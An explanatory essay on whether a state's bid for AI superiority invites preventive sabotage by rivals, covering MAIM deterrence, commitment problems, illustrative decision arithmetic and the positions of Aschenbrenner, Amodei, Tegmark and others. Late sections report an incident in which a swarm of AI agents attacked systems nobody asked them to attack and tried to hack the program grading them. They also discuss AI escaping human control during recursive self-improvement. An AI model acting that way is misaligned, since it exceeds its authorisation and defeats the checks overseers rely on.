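# Bids for AI superiority and the incentive to sabotage them first

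## Why a bid for AI superiority could provoke an attack

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, and superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some strategists expect the first state to build such systems to surpass every other state economically and militarily, and some want their own government to say openly that it intends to be that state. A bid for AI superiority is an effort by a state or alliance to gain an AI lead large enough to dominate its rivals. The bid is declared when leaders or official bodies state this aim publicly. Discussions of such bids usually focus on the United States, which leads in the most advanced models, and China, its nearest competitor.

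Announcing a bid for AI superiority may speed the work by attracting money, chips and researchers, but it also alerts rivals. A rival that expects to end up at the winner's mercy has a reason to wreck the project while it still can, and an attack on the project could grow into a war between nuclear powers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that China would not stand by while the United States ran a project with the stated goal of lasting global dominance. Based on that expectation, the paper proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any such bid.

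### How large the lead would have to be

A state that bids for AI superiority seeks a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could not mount serious resistance. Such a lead is hard to achieve because nuclear weapons let weak states hold off strong ones. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. This depends on a secure second strike, meaning forces that can survive a first attack and retaliate, such as submarines at sea or missile launchers that move by road.

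The political scientist James Fearon points out in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that North Korea's nuclear forces leave it fairly safe from invasion, even though it has a tiny economy and about 7 percent of the population of the United States. Explosive economic growth would therefore not be enough to give an AI leader a decisive strategic advantage over China or Russia. The leader would also need a way to destroy their nuclear arsenals or block the warheads.

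Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might let a state overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, for instance by revealing where submarines are hiding or by making missile defence work. They call this a strategic monopoly and distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries by other means while nuclear deterrence still holds. Fearon doubts that AGI would overturn the nuclear standoff.

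### Kinds of attack and kinds of deterrence

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a preemptive attack aims to forestall a blow that the attacker believes is imminent. Sabotaging an unfinished AI project is preventive, although several writers on AI call it preemptive. Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND notes in his chapter of the same volume that a preemptive war may be lawful but a merely preventive one usually is not. He uses "preventive attack" broadly, to cover cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as well as missile strikes. That broad sense is useful here because few people expect a campaign against an AI project to begin with missiles.

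Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack, either by threatening retaliation that would make an attack not worthwhile (deterrence by punishment) or through defences that make an attack unlikely to succeed (deterrence by denial). According to Mueller, denial works only if attacking has a downside. Where the downside is very small, a state has little reason not to try, however slim its chances.

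### The promise a rising state cannot keep

A bidder could try to calm its rivals by promising not to abuse its lead, but political scientists have explained why such a promise may fail. Because war is destructive, two states can in principle always find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) offers reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One is that states hide their strength and resolve, and so misjudge each other. Another is the commitment problem. No authority above states can hold them to a deal, and a state whose power is growing will later have reason to break the deal it makes today.

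Suppose one state is rising and the other declining. The rising state can offer generous terms now, even everything in dispute. But both states can foresee that once it is stronger, it will demand as much as its new power allows, and the weaker state will have to accept. If the declining state's power is going to fall steeply enough, nothing the rising state can give now makes up for the loss, and the declining state does better by fighting while its odds are good.

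Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the condition a compact form. Let Δ be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war, and d the fraction of the disputed goods that a war would destroy. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state fights when

Δ × (1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, Δ has to exceed 0.25, meaning that the riser's chance of victory must jump by more than 25 percentage points between one round of bargaining and the next. Slow growth spread over many rounds does not meet this condition, which is why Powell stresses shifts that are both large and rapid. If war would destroy half or more, Δ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible for a change in probability. A full nuclear exchange would surely destroy more than half. On this arithmetic, a rational state would not start one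 to stop a rival's AI project, but it might well consider sabotage as a less destructive way to stop the shift in power. The danger is that sabotage could lead to a nuclear exchange.

Fearon assumes that the two states understand each other's motives perfectly, and neither need be aggressive. The declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once the other has grown, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later. His main example is 1914, when German leaders ran a serious risk of war partly because Russian military power was growing. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, where a more assertive Russian policy threatened the stability of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. But nobody could have enforced the promise, so it was not worth making. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, and Fearon concludes that the preventive motive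 made them more willing to gamble but did not cause the war alone.

AI could make both parts of the problem worse. The shift might be very fast. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design their successors, and calculate that even a tenfold speedup would compress a decade of AI development into a year. The shift might also end outside enforcement. Ordinary treaties have some force because other countries can cut trade or military ties with a state that breaks them. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (2025) that a decisive strategic advantage removes this check by definition, because nobody is left who can punish the holder. Delaney puts the chance that a country which builds superintelligence alone would gain such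 an advantage at more than half. That figure is a personal judgement, but the argument holds as long as a rival takes the possibility seriously.

Delaney adds that rivals do not object to superintelligence itself. If the bidder could somehow guarantee to share the wealth and leave other countries alone, most rivals would much prefer that to risking nuclear war. Fearon's model contains a similar partial remedy. A rising state can gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, because doing so may avert an attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" as an example, in which a power that gained territory let the others gain some too.

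### A rule for the rival's choice

The theory explains why a rival might want to strike. Whether it would depends on numbers, and a simple decision rule helps to keep them apart. The rule is only an illustration, and so are all the figures below. It uses four quantities:

- q, the chance that the bid succeeds if the rival leaves it alone
- s, the chance that sabotage stops it
- L, the rival's loss if the bidder comes to dominate it
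- c, the expected cost of the attack to the rival, retaliation included

L and c share a scale on which 0 is no loss and 1 is the loss of everything the state values. If the rival does nothing, its expected loss is q × L. If it attacks, the bid survives with probability 1 − s, so the rival still expects to lose q × (1 − s) × L, and it pays c as well. Subtract one from the other, and the rival gains from sabotage when

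q × s × L > c

A rival might rate domination as nearly the worst thing that could happen to it (L = 0.8), give sabotage an even chance of working (s = 0.5), and put the expected downside of sabotage at c = 0.2. With these values, it has reason to attack once it puts the bid's chance of success, q, above 0.5. While the bid looks like a long shot, with q = 0.3, the product q × s × L is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12. That is less than 0.2, so the rival holds off. Then the bidder's government declares that it will win the race and commits state resources to the effort. The rival raises its estimate of q to 0.6, which raises the product to 0.24 and gives it reason to attack.

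The relevant q is the one the rival's leaders believe. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that for deterrence the true rate of progress matters less than what decision-makers believe about it, and he advises a leading state not to oversell the military power of AGI to an insecure rival. A declaration can change those beliefs without any change in the laboratory. It can also raise L, because a rival that had thought the project was commercial now learns that its purpose is dominance. If the rival had still expected to lose only half as much (L = 0.4), the same q of 0.6 would have given 0.12 and no attack. A government's description of its aim may therefore affect the risk of attack as much as its speed of progress does.

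The rule also quantifies Mueller's warning about attacks that carry little downside for the attacker. Suppose the rival would lose just 0.01 by mounting a covert operation that the victim would probably never trace. Even if q is 0.3 and the chance of success is only one in ten, the left side is 0.024, which is more than 0.01, so the attempt is worth making. A bidder that deterred every missile strike could therefore still face repeated small attacks.

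The rule assumes that a failed attack leaves q unchanged, but a real one might make the bidder try harder or alert it to its weak points. The rule also omits the possibility that the bidder loses control of its own AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as a second threat to the rival's survival. Including that threat would strengthen the case for attack.

### The closing window

The analysis so far assumes that the rival must decide now whether to attack. In practice it can also wait, which has value because it may learn that the bid is failing and needs no sabotage. Suppose that within a year the rival will know for certain whether the bid will succeed, and that the project will be as exposed then as it is today. If the rival attacks now, on an estimate of q = 0.6, its expected net gain is 0.24 − 0.2 = 0.04. If it waits, it will attack only in the 60 percent of cases in which the bid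 is on course. It gains 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.2 in each of those cases, which averages 0.12 across all cases, three times the expected gain from attacking now.

If the bidder spends that year protecting, hiding, dispersing or duplicating its facilities, the rival expects s, the chance that an attack succeeds, to fall from 0.5 to 0.1. With q still at 0.6, the expected benefit of attacking next year would be 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.048, less than the 0.2 the rival would lose by attacking. Even if the rival were by then certain that the bid would succeed, the benefit would be only 0.08. Waiting is therefore worth nothing. The rival must either attack today for a small expected gain of 0.04 or give up the option for good, before it knows whether the bid would have worked. Defences that would make the bidder safer once finished thus give the rival a reason to attack before they are complete.

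But a closing window makes an attack more urgent only if the attack is already worthwhile. With q at 0.3, sabotage fails the test both this year and next, so the rival should leave the project alone no matter how fast the defences go up.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite two precedents from the nuclear age for this way of thinking. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. In both cases the opportunity passed without a strike. These precedents show that the temptation to strike first is real, but that governments can resist it when the consequences look severe or success looks doubtful.

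### Where opinions divide, and who might strike whom

Most disagreements about sabotage in the AI race are over these four quantities. On q, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, which would keep their estimate low until events forced it up. In defending the nuclear standoff, Fearon in effect argues that L is smaller than enthusiasts suppose, at least for a state with a well-protected arsenal. On s, Hendrycks and colleagues regard sabotage as relatively easy, while Mueller thinks the American AI sector is already large and varied enough to be hard to attack effectively. The cost c depends largely on whether the victim can identify the attacker and would then retaliate, which the bidder has to calculate for itself.

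China is not the only state that might make this calculation, and a state bidding for AI superiority has to consider how its most frightened rival would react. Russia is not a leading AI developer, but it has a large nuclear arsenal and a record of reacting when it thinks its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack is in danger. Fearon notes that Russian worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that such defences cannot stop.

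If China pulled ahead, the United States would face the choice described here, and Mueller treats each country as both a possible attacker and a possible target. The leader might also attack to stop a laggard from catching up. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash compared scenarios for preventive military action in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025). They judged the probability of war to be low, but found an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI more likely than an attack to prevent one.

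## The case for openly seeking AI superiority

People who want democracies to lead in AI know that China would resent it, but they think a Chinese lead would be far worse and even a tie would be dangerous. Between June and November 2024, a former OpenAI researcher, the head of a rival AI company and a commission that advises the US Congress publicly called for the United States or its allies to get well ahead.

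### Three calls for a lead

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extended trends in computing power and algorithms to predict AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence roughly a year later. "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage," he wrote, and he wanted the United States to have it first. He thought this would require an industrial mobilisation large enough to raise American electricity production by tens of percent. It would also require much tighter security, since in his view the leading laboratories were handing their key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". He expected the government to take charge of developing superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle it.

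In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI. The coalition would secure the supply chain, build quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use its advantage in AI to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it.

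The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that reports to Congress every year, made the most official of the three calls. In November 2024 it recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It called for multiyear government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the goods they need. The recommendation was not binding on Congress, but adopting it would be an open bid for AI superiority, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn against this kind of project.

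Business leaders used similar language. As Transformer recounts in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. It told the new president that "America Must Win the AI War".

### Why they prefer a lead to parity

Aschenbrenner's main argument is that a large lead would make AI development safer. If two countries were only months apart, each would rush through the most dangerous stage of development for fear of the other. A country with a two-year lead could use part of it to make its systems safe, but a two-month lead would leave no time to spare. He considers a treaty between near-equals fanciful, because whichever side broke it first might win outright.

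Amodei's argument is mostly about who would hold the power. He called AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate" and concluded that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. He gave fuller reasoning in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If one country's military controlled it and nobody else had an equivalent, the contest would resemble a war between humans and mice. Others could defend themselves only with comparable AI, and they might never catch up, because each generation of AI can help build the next.

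A balance of power would not satisfy him either. If several blocs each had powerful AI and none could conquer the others, an autocratic bloc could still use its AI to repress its own people, who would have no comparable AI to resist with. He therefore wants democracies to have more AI than they need to defend themselves. He writes that a coalition with "predominance in powerful AI" could also contain autocracies and limit their abuses.

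Amodei also does not trust nuclear weapons to protect a country that falls behind. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, he thinks AI might locate submarines, and he adds that it might manipulate the people who operate nuclear forces or disable the satellites that detect launches. A takeover through surveillance and propaganda might never produce a clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. Amodei accepts that the deterrent may hold but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it.

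This reasoning is a problem for Amodei's own strategy because it applies equally to China. If American leaders cannot count on their arsenal against a Chinese AI lead, Chinese leaders cannot count on their smaller one against an American lead. The more convincing Chinese leaders find his account of what happens to the loser, the more reason they have to stop the likely winner.

### What rivals would get for giving way

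Both men borrow from nuclear diplomacy, in which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that agreed not to build weapons. Amodei expected the coalition to keep attracting countries until even its worst adversaries would do better to stop competing and take the benefits. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, welcomes the possibility that AI's benefits might first reward autocracies for not attacking democracies. AI would then defeat censorship and improve education until the Chinese people carried out democratic reforms themselves. A CCP leader would see this as an offer of prosperity in exchange for the eventual end of party rule.

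Aschenbrenner's terms are easier on the regime. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept rules against the spread of dangerous AI. But he has described the stakes in a way that makes the promise of non-interference hard to believe. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach quotes an interview in which he listed "whether the CCP survives" among the things the race would decide. The Commission's recommendation contains no offer to China at all.

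Both offers run into the commitment problem, because nobody could hold the winner to them. The timing of Aschenbrenner's offer is also a problem, because he would make it when American victory was already clear, which is when a rival has most reason to attack. In the decision rule from the previous section, the rival gains from sabotage when q × s × L exceeds c. If the bid is certain to succeed (q = 1), and we keep the earlier illustrative values for the chance that sabotage works (s = 0.5) and its cost to the rival (c = 0.2), the rival gains by attacking whenever its loss from being dominated, L, is more than 0.4. If it initially believed that L was 0.8, the offer would have to convince it that losing would be at most half as bad as it had thought.

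The offer would not have to be as persuasive if sabotage were unlikely to succeed. At s = 0.1, sabotage would not be worthwhile even if the rival expected to lose everything. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore needs well-protected laboratories first, and then a generous offer.

### What they say about an attack on the project

Aschenbrenner foresees sabotage, and one of his reasons for offering a deal is to avoid last-ditch military attempts by rivals to stop the Western effort. But he places this danger near the end of the race, when the loser can see that it has lost. He most urgently demands protection against theft of secrets and of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI system. Guarding against spies would also make some kinds of sabotage harder, but it would not stop a missile or keep a data centre supplied with power.

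In 2024 Amodei mentioned sabotage only as something superiority would prevent. In his view, democracies that led in AI would be strong enough to keep autocracies from undermining, conquering or sabotaging them. He did not discuss the years when democracies would be visibly pursuing that strength but would not yet have it. During those years, a rival would be tempted to act before the window described in the previous section closed.

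The defence of democratic predominance in *The Adolescence of Technology* has the same gap. Amodei comes closest to the subject in a footnote, where he observes that countries might disagree about whether nuclear deterrence still works, which could destabilise relations between nuclear powers. He also wants democracies to use AI to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". If an American government followed that advice, China could expect covert attacks well before anyone had won, and would have less reason to hold back its own.

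The Commission did not address the risk in its recommendation. The original Manhattan Project was secret, and the United States' wartime enemies could not have wrecked it. A programme that Congress debated and funded in public would have neither advantage.

### Harden, conceal and retaliate

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who both work on AI policy, outline a fuller answer in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They are mainly concerned with whether MAIM describes how states would really behave, and they doubt that it does. They point out that the United States could refuse to go along with it. It could protect or disperse its AI projects so that attacks fail. It could make its progress difficult to judge, so that an attacker would not know where or when to strike. It could also commit in advance to massive retaliation.

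These measures affect different parts of the rival's calculation. In the earlier example, the rival expected to gain slightly from an attack (0.24 against 0.2). Hardening that cut s from 0.5 to 0.3 would lower the 0.24 to 0.144 and remove the reason to attack. Even without hardening, a threat of retaliation that raised c from 0.2 to 0.3 would also remove it.

Concealment is less dependable. It may confuse an attacker about its targets, which lowers s further, but it also leaves the rival unsure of q. If a frightened rival put q at 0.9, the hardened project would again be worth attacking, since 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 is 0.216. This uncertainty is a particular problem for a declared bid, because the rival knows what the bidder wants but cannot see how much progress it has made. In that case, only the threat of retaliation would hold the rival back.

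Wildeford and Delaney call the posture risky, but say it "isn't obviously riskier" than a sabotage regime without firm agreement on red lines and escalation ladders. A red line is a threshold that would bring a response if crossed, and an escalation ladder ranks the actions states may take against each other by severity. Without agreement on these, the United States would not know which advance might bring an attack, and China would not know how severely the United States might respond to an attack. Either side could misjudge the other and start a war, which the regime was supposed to prevent.

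Wildeford and Delaney also think it may be possible to deter attacks on AI projects. They cite the first Trump administration's nuclear posture review, which they say left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hardening AI projects would also deter attacks by making them less likely to succeed.

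Finally, they consider what the United States would give up by accepting the rival regime. To make it stable, Washington might have to negotiate a treaty with a government it distrusts, develop new ways to verify compliance, and perhaps even leave its own AI facilities open to attack. It would preserve the present balance of power and abandon the chance to use AI to make the world "more liberal and democratic". Domestic opponents could portray this as giving in to blackmail. The harden-and-retaliate posture, by contrast, keeps outright victory possible.

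Wildeford and Delaney defend the posture cautiously. They compare it with a version of MAIM in which the two sides have coordinated badly, and leave open that a well-coordinated version might be safer. They also describe the posture once it is complete, with strong defences and a threat that rivals already believe. A government would need years to build those defences, and rivals could watch much of the work. Opinions differ on whether hardening would calm or alarm them. One MAIM co-author argued in a reply beneath the article that states should keep each other's AI projects vulnerable.

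### Tegmark's objection

Even a project safe from rivals might fail from within. This is the basis of the best-known criticism of the entente strategy, *The Hopium Wars* (2024), which the physicist Max Tegmark published in the same month as Amodei's proposal. Tegmark calls the strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests, whatever one thinks of China. He argues that "the only winners will be machines" if the United States and China race to AGI.

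Tegmark reasons that researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so a country that races to build it first will be unable to control it and will gain nothing from its lead. He would have both governments forbid their own companies to build AGI until the companies can show that they can control it, much as governments already require safety evidence for new medicines. Each government would have a selfish reason to do this even if the other did not. The two could then press the rest of the world to adopt the same standard, while everyone continued to benefit from narrower AI tools.

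One answer is that the control problem may be solvable in time. Aschenbrenner considers it unsolved but solvable, though he warns that things could go badly wrong during a rapid intelligence explosion. Someone who expects to build and test a powerful system safely in a sealed laboratory can want to be first without believing that the race is suicidal.

Amodei gave what amounts to another answer in January 2026, although he did not present it as a reply to Tegmark. He wrote that if companies in democratic countries all stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to make them stop. He argued that denying China chips for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could "spend" on building AI more carefully while staying ahead.

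Amodei's answer is a strong argument against hoping for mutual restraint, but it answers Tegmark's central point less well because it assumes that a few years will be enough. Stefan Bauschard, a writer on AI and education, finds a related weakness in Amodei's later work. In *The Race to What?* (2026), he observes that Amodei warns of AI systems escaping human control, yet treats the same systems as obedient instruments of the state when discussing China.

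### How far Amodei has moved

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". Anthropic took the same general line in a May 2026 paper, arguing that elected governments, not authoritarian regimes, should be responsible for the norms of advanced AI. In June, Amodei turned to domestic rules. He asked for independent testing of the most powerful models and for government authority to block those that posed unacceptable risks (Ryan 2026, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*).

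By September, Amodei wanted to slow down, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought even an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

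His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

- AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to do at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

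The third step is the clearest departure from the entente of 2024, in which adversaries would accept the coalition's terms once they had fallen behind. The first step is also hard to reconcile with the concealment that Wildeford and Delaney describe, because outside evaluators who report incidents and confirm that a company is keeping its commitments make its progress easier to see.

Amodei wants the United States to stay ahead even if it slows down. He wrote that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" that American companies hold over authoritarian regimes, above all the CCP. The journalist Alex Shultz quotes this passage in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026) and accuses him of agitating for an AI Cold War. Amodei argued that if the United States slowed by more than its lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead and could "militarily dominate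 democracies". He therefore wanted to keep chips and chip-making equipment from China, tighten security at AI companies, and stop Chinese firms from training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as expecting such measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period in which he thinks AI will matter most to the balance of power.

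The method of the bid has therefore changed more than its purpose. In 2024, the coalition was to win by building quickly and holding its adversaries back. In 2026, it would build more slowly and rely more on holding them back. The plan also puts more emphasis on using the lead as time to work on safety, which was already the idea behind the buffer in Amodei's January essay and Aschenbrenner's argument for a two-year lead.

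Some of this should reassure a rival considering sabotage, because slower progress reduces the risk of the large and rapid shift in power that Powell considers most dangerous. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further by proposing principles for legislation. One of them, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such self-improvement is essentially the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues regard as a bid for dominance. An American law against it would remove one of the strongest reasons for a preventive attack, provided China could confirm that American companies were obeying.

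But a rival also cares about the gap between the two countries, and Amodei wants that gap to grow. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, according to which Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the AI effort itself if they believed that American companies were close to AGI.

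The first public reaction from China was hostile. According to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), an editorial in the state-backed Global Times dismissed the September essay as a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. The editorial is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately intend, and calling a policy hostile is much less serious than deciding to sabotage it. But it does show that a proposal to slow down can look like a bid for superiority when its author also promises to widen the lead.

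## The case for deterring such bids by threatening sabotage

Some strategists want the leading states to accept that none of them can safely try for AI superiority. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) makes the fullest case for this. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Six weeks before the paper appeared, Alexandr Wang had told Donald Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war.

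*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that the United States keep competing in AI by making more chips at home and using AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces, while keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. It opposes only attempts to gain lasting dominance through superintelligence. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that attempted this would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded, and so would have little reason to begin.

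### A threat whether or not the makers keep control

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that rivals would probably threaten or carry out sabotage against a bid for superintelligence, because they are endangered whether or not its makers keep control of it. Makers who keep control can use the AI against other states, perhaps even nuclear-armed ones. If they lose control, it may endanger every state, including their own allies.

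The possibility of losing control limits how far a bidder can calm its rivals by promising to behave well. In the decision rule introduced earlier, L stood for the rival's loss if the bidder came to dominate it. Let k be the chance that the makers keep control, and M the rival's loss if they don't. The rival's expected loss from a finished superintelligence is then

k × L + (1 − k) × M

Suppose the rival thinks the bidder has a 0.7 chance of keeping control of its AI (k), and that losing control would mean the loss of everything (M = 1). If the rival expects harsh treatment from a bidder that keeps control (L = 0.8), its expected loss from a successful bid is 0.86. A convincing promise of good treatment that halved L to 0.4 would lower this only to 0.58. Suppose also that the bid has a 0.7 chance of success, and that sabotage has an even chance of working and would itself cause the rival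 a loss of 0.2. If the rival considered only domination, the promise would prevent an attack, because the expected benefit of sabotage would be 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14, which is less than 0.2. If it also counts loss of control, the expected benefit is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.203, and an attack is just worthwhile. To prevent one, the bidder would have to show both that its intentions were good and that its AI was safe.

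Several states might instead reach superintelligence at about the same time. None would then dominate the others, though any of them might still lose control of it. Wildeford and Delaney took this possibility seriously in April 2025. They put China about six months behind the United States and thought China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. The fear of domination therefore assumes that something could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

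### Intelligence recursion

Hendrycks and colleagues think an intelligence recursion could do this. AI systems already help human researchers build better AI. In a recursion, the AI systems would do all the research themselves.

The paper illustrates this with a single AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. If its owner made 10,000 copies, they would supply as much raw research effort as a million people, running around the clock. In the interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks guessed that OpenAI had about 200 researchers at the time. Progress would not rise in proportion to research effort, because experiments also need chips and time. But the paper's argument requires only the tenfold speedup mentioned earlier, which would fit a decade of development into a year.

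A tenfold speedup would turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose the leader starts its recursion six months before its rival can. In that time it makes five years' worth of progress at the old rate. The rival is still six months behind on the calendar, but the capability gap is ten times what it was. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) use this reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, to answer Wildeford and Delaney's doubt that either country could pull far ahead.

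Hendrycks and colleagues also think people are most likely to lose control during a recursion, because the AI systems would have wide freedom to design their successors and humans would oversee very little of the work. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the three most cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all think this could happen. A recursion therefore creates both of the dangers that would lead a rival to attack, and it would alarm the bidder's allies too.

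Recursion is also a practical thing to deter because states could give it up and still use AI for almost everything else. Hendrycks expects them to go on competing in robotics, chips and drones. How clearly a rival could see a recursion begin is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall and colleagues, suggests that the use of coding agents in AI engineering may already be an early stage of one.

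### Against a Manhattan Project and a voluntary moratorium

Hendrycks and colleagues present deterrence as an alternative to two other policies. One is a government crash programme like the Manhattan Project, which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended four months earlier. They argue that the United States could not hide it. A vast new computing complex in the desert would be visible to satellites, and, as Hendrycks said in the interview, people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. China could then attack it. Such a programme makes sense only if rivals would rather accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of an uncontrolled AI, than act to stop the programme.

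Staffing would also be a problem. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at the leading American companies. A project that excluded them would lose much of its talent, but including them would make it hard to keep secrets from Beijing. He also thought that by 2025 the competition had become too close for the United States to count on a substantial lead.

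The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds this too pessimistic. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, he accepts that a crash programme might provoke China but doubts that China would risk war over something so speculative. His reason is that governments have rarely launched preventive strikes, even when the threat was clearer. He still thinks the race is a bad idea, partly because it would force China to try much harder.

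The other policy is a voluntary moratorium, in which states promise to stop AI development now or when their systems show certain dangerous abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want many of those abilities, such as hacking, so a test that revealed one might encourage a government to continue. They also argue that neither side could check that the other had stopped, so both would carry on for fear that the other was working in secret.

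This objection is strong against a bare exchange of promises but weaker against Max Tegmark's proposal that each government restrain its own companies whether or not its rivals do the same. But few governments are convinced that they would lose control of AGI, and Hendrycks and colleagues want a policy that works on those that aren't convinced. They think the ability to disable a rival's project would make a later agreement enforceable.

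### The escalation ladder

The paper arranges a rival's possible responses as an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, to learn what a competitor is building and how far along it is. The next rung is covert sabotage, which slows or spoils the project without revealing who is responsible, or even that an attack has taken place. If this fails, the rival can disrupt the work with overt cyberattacks.

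Physical strikes on data centres come next. Hendrycks and colleagues include them because some leaders might judge them less dangerous than letting one state dominate or destroy the world, but expect milder measures to be enough. The top rung is broader hostilities, in which the rival threatens things unrelated to AI, or the two states follow existing paths of military escalation. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds nuclear attacks to the upper rungs and expects China to be far less likely to use the severe options than the mild ones.

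An escalation ladder lets a rival start small and stop once the project stops. Each step can also serve as a warning of the next. Hendrycks and Khoja rely heavily on this second use, arguing that an early, limited attack can show what a rival will tolerate if talks have failed to do so.

### How states would maintain the regime

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect MAIM to stay stable by itself, and several of the measures they propose for maintaining it come from the Cold War. They argue that each side should know the order of the steps in escalation and know that the other is ready to take them, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want states to build large AI data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with many missile silos, so that an attack would endanger fewer civilians.

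Rivals should be able to tell a data centre running a recursion from one that only runs chatbots, and the threat of sabotage gives them leverage to demand the information they need to do so. The precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over and photograph their territory. The paper also suggests that AI systems might one day carry out inspections. An AI inspector could examine code on site and report only whether the facility was obeying the rules. This would protect commercial and military secrets better than a human inspection would, because a human would remember the code.

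Finally, states should agree not to fortify their AI projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A country with a good missile shield might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation, so both countries were safer if both remained vulnerable. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

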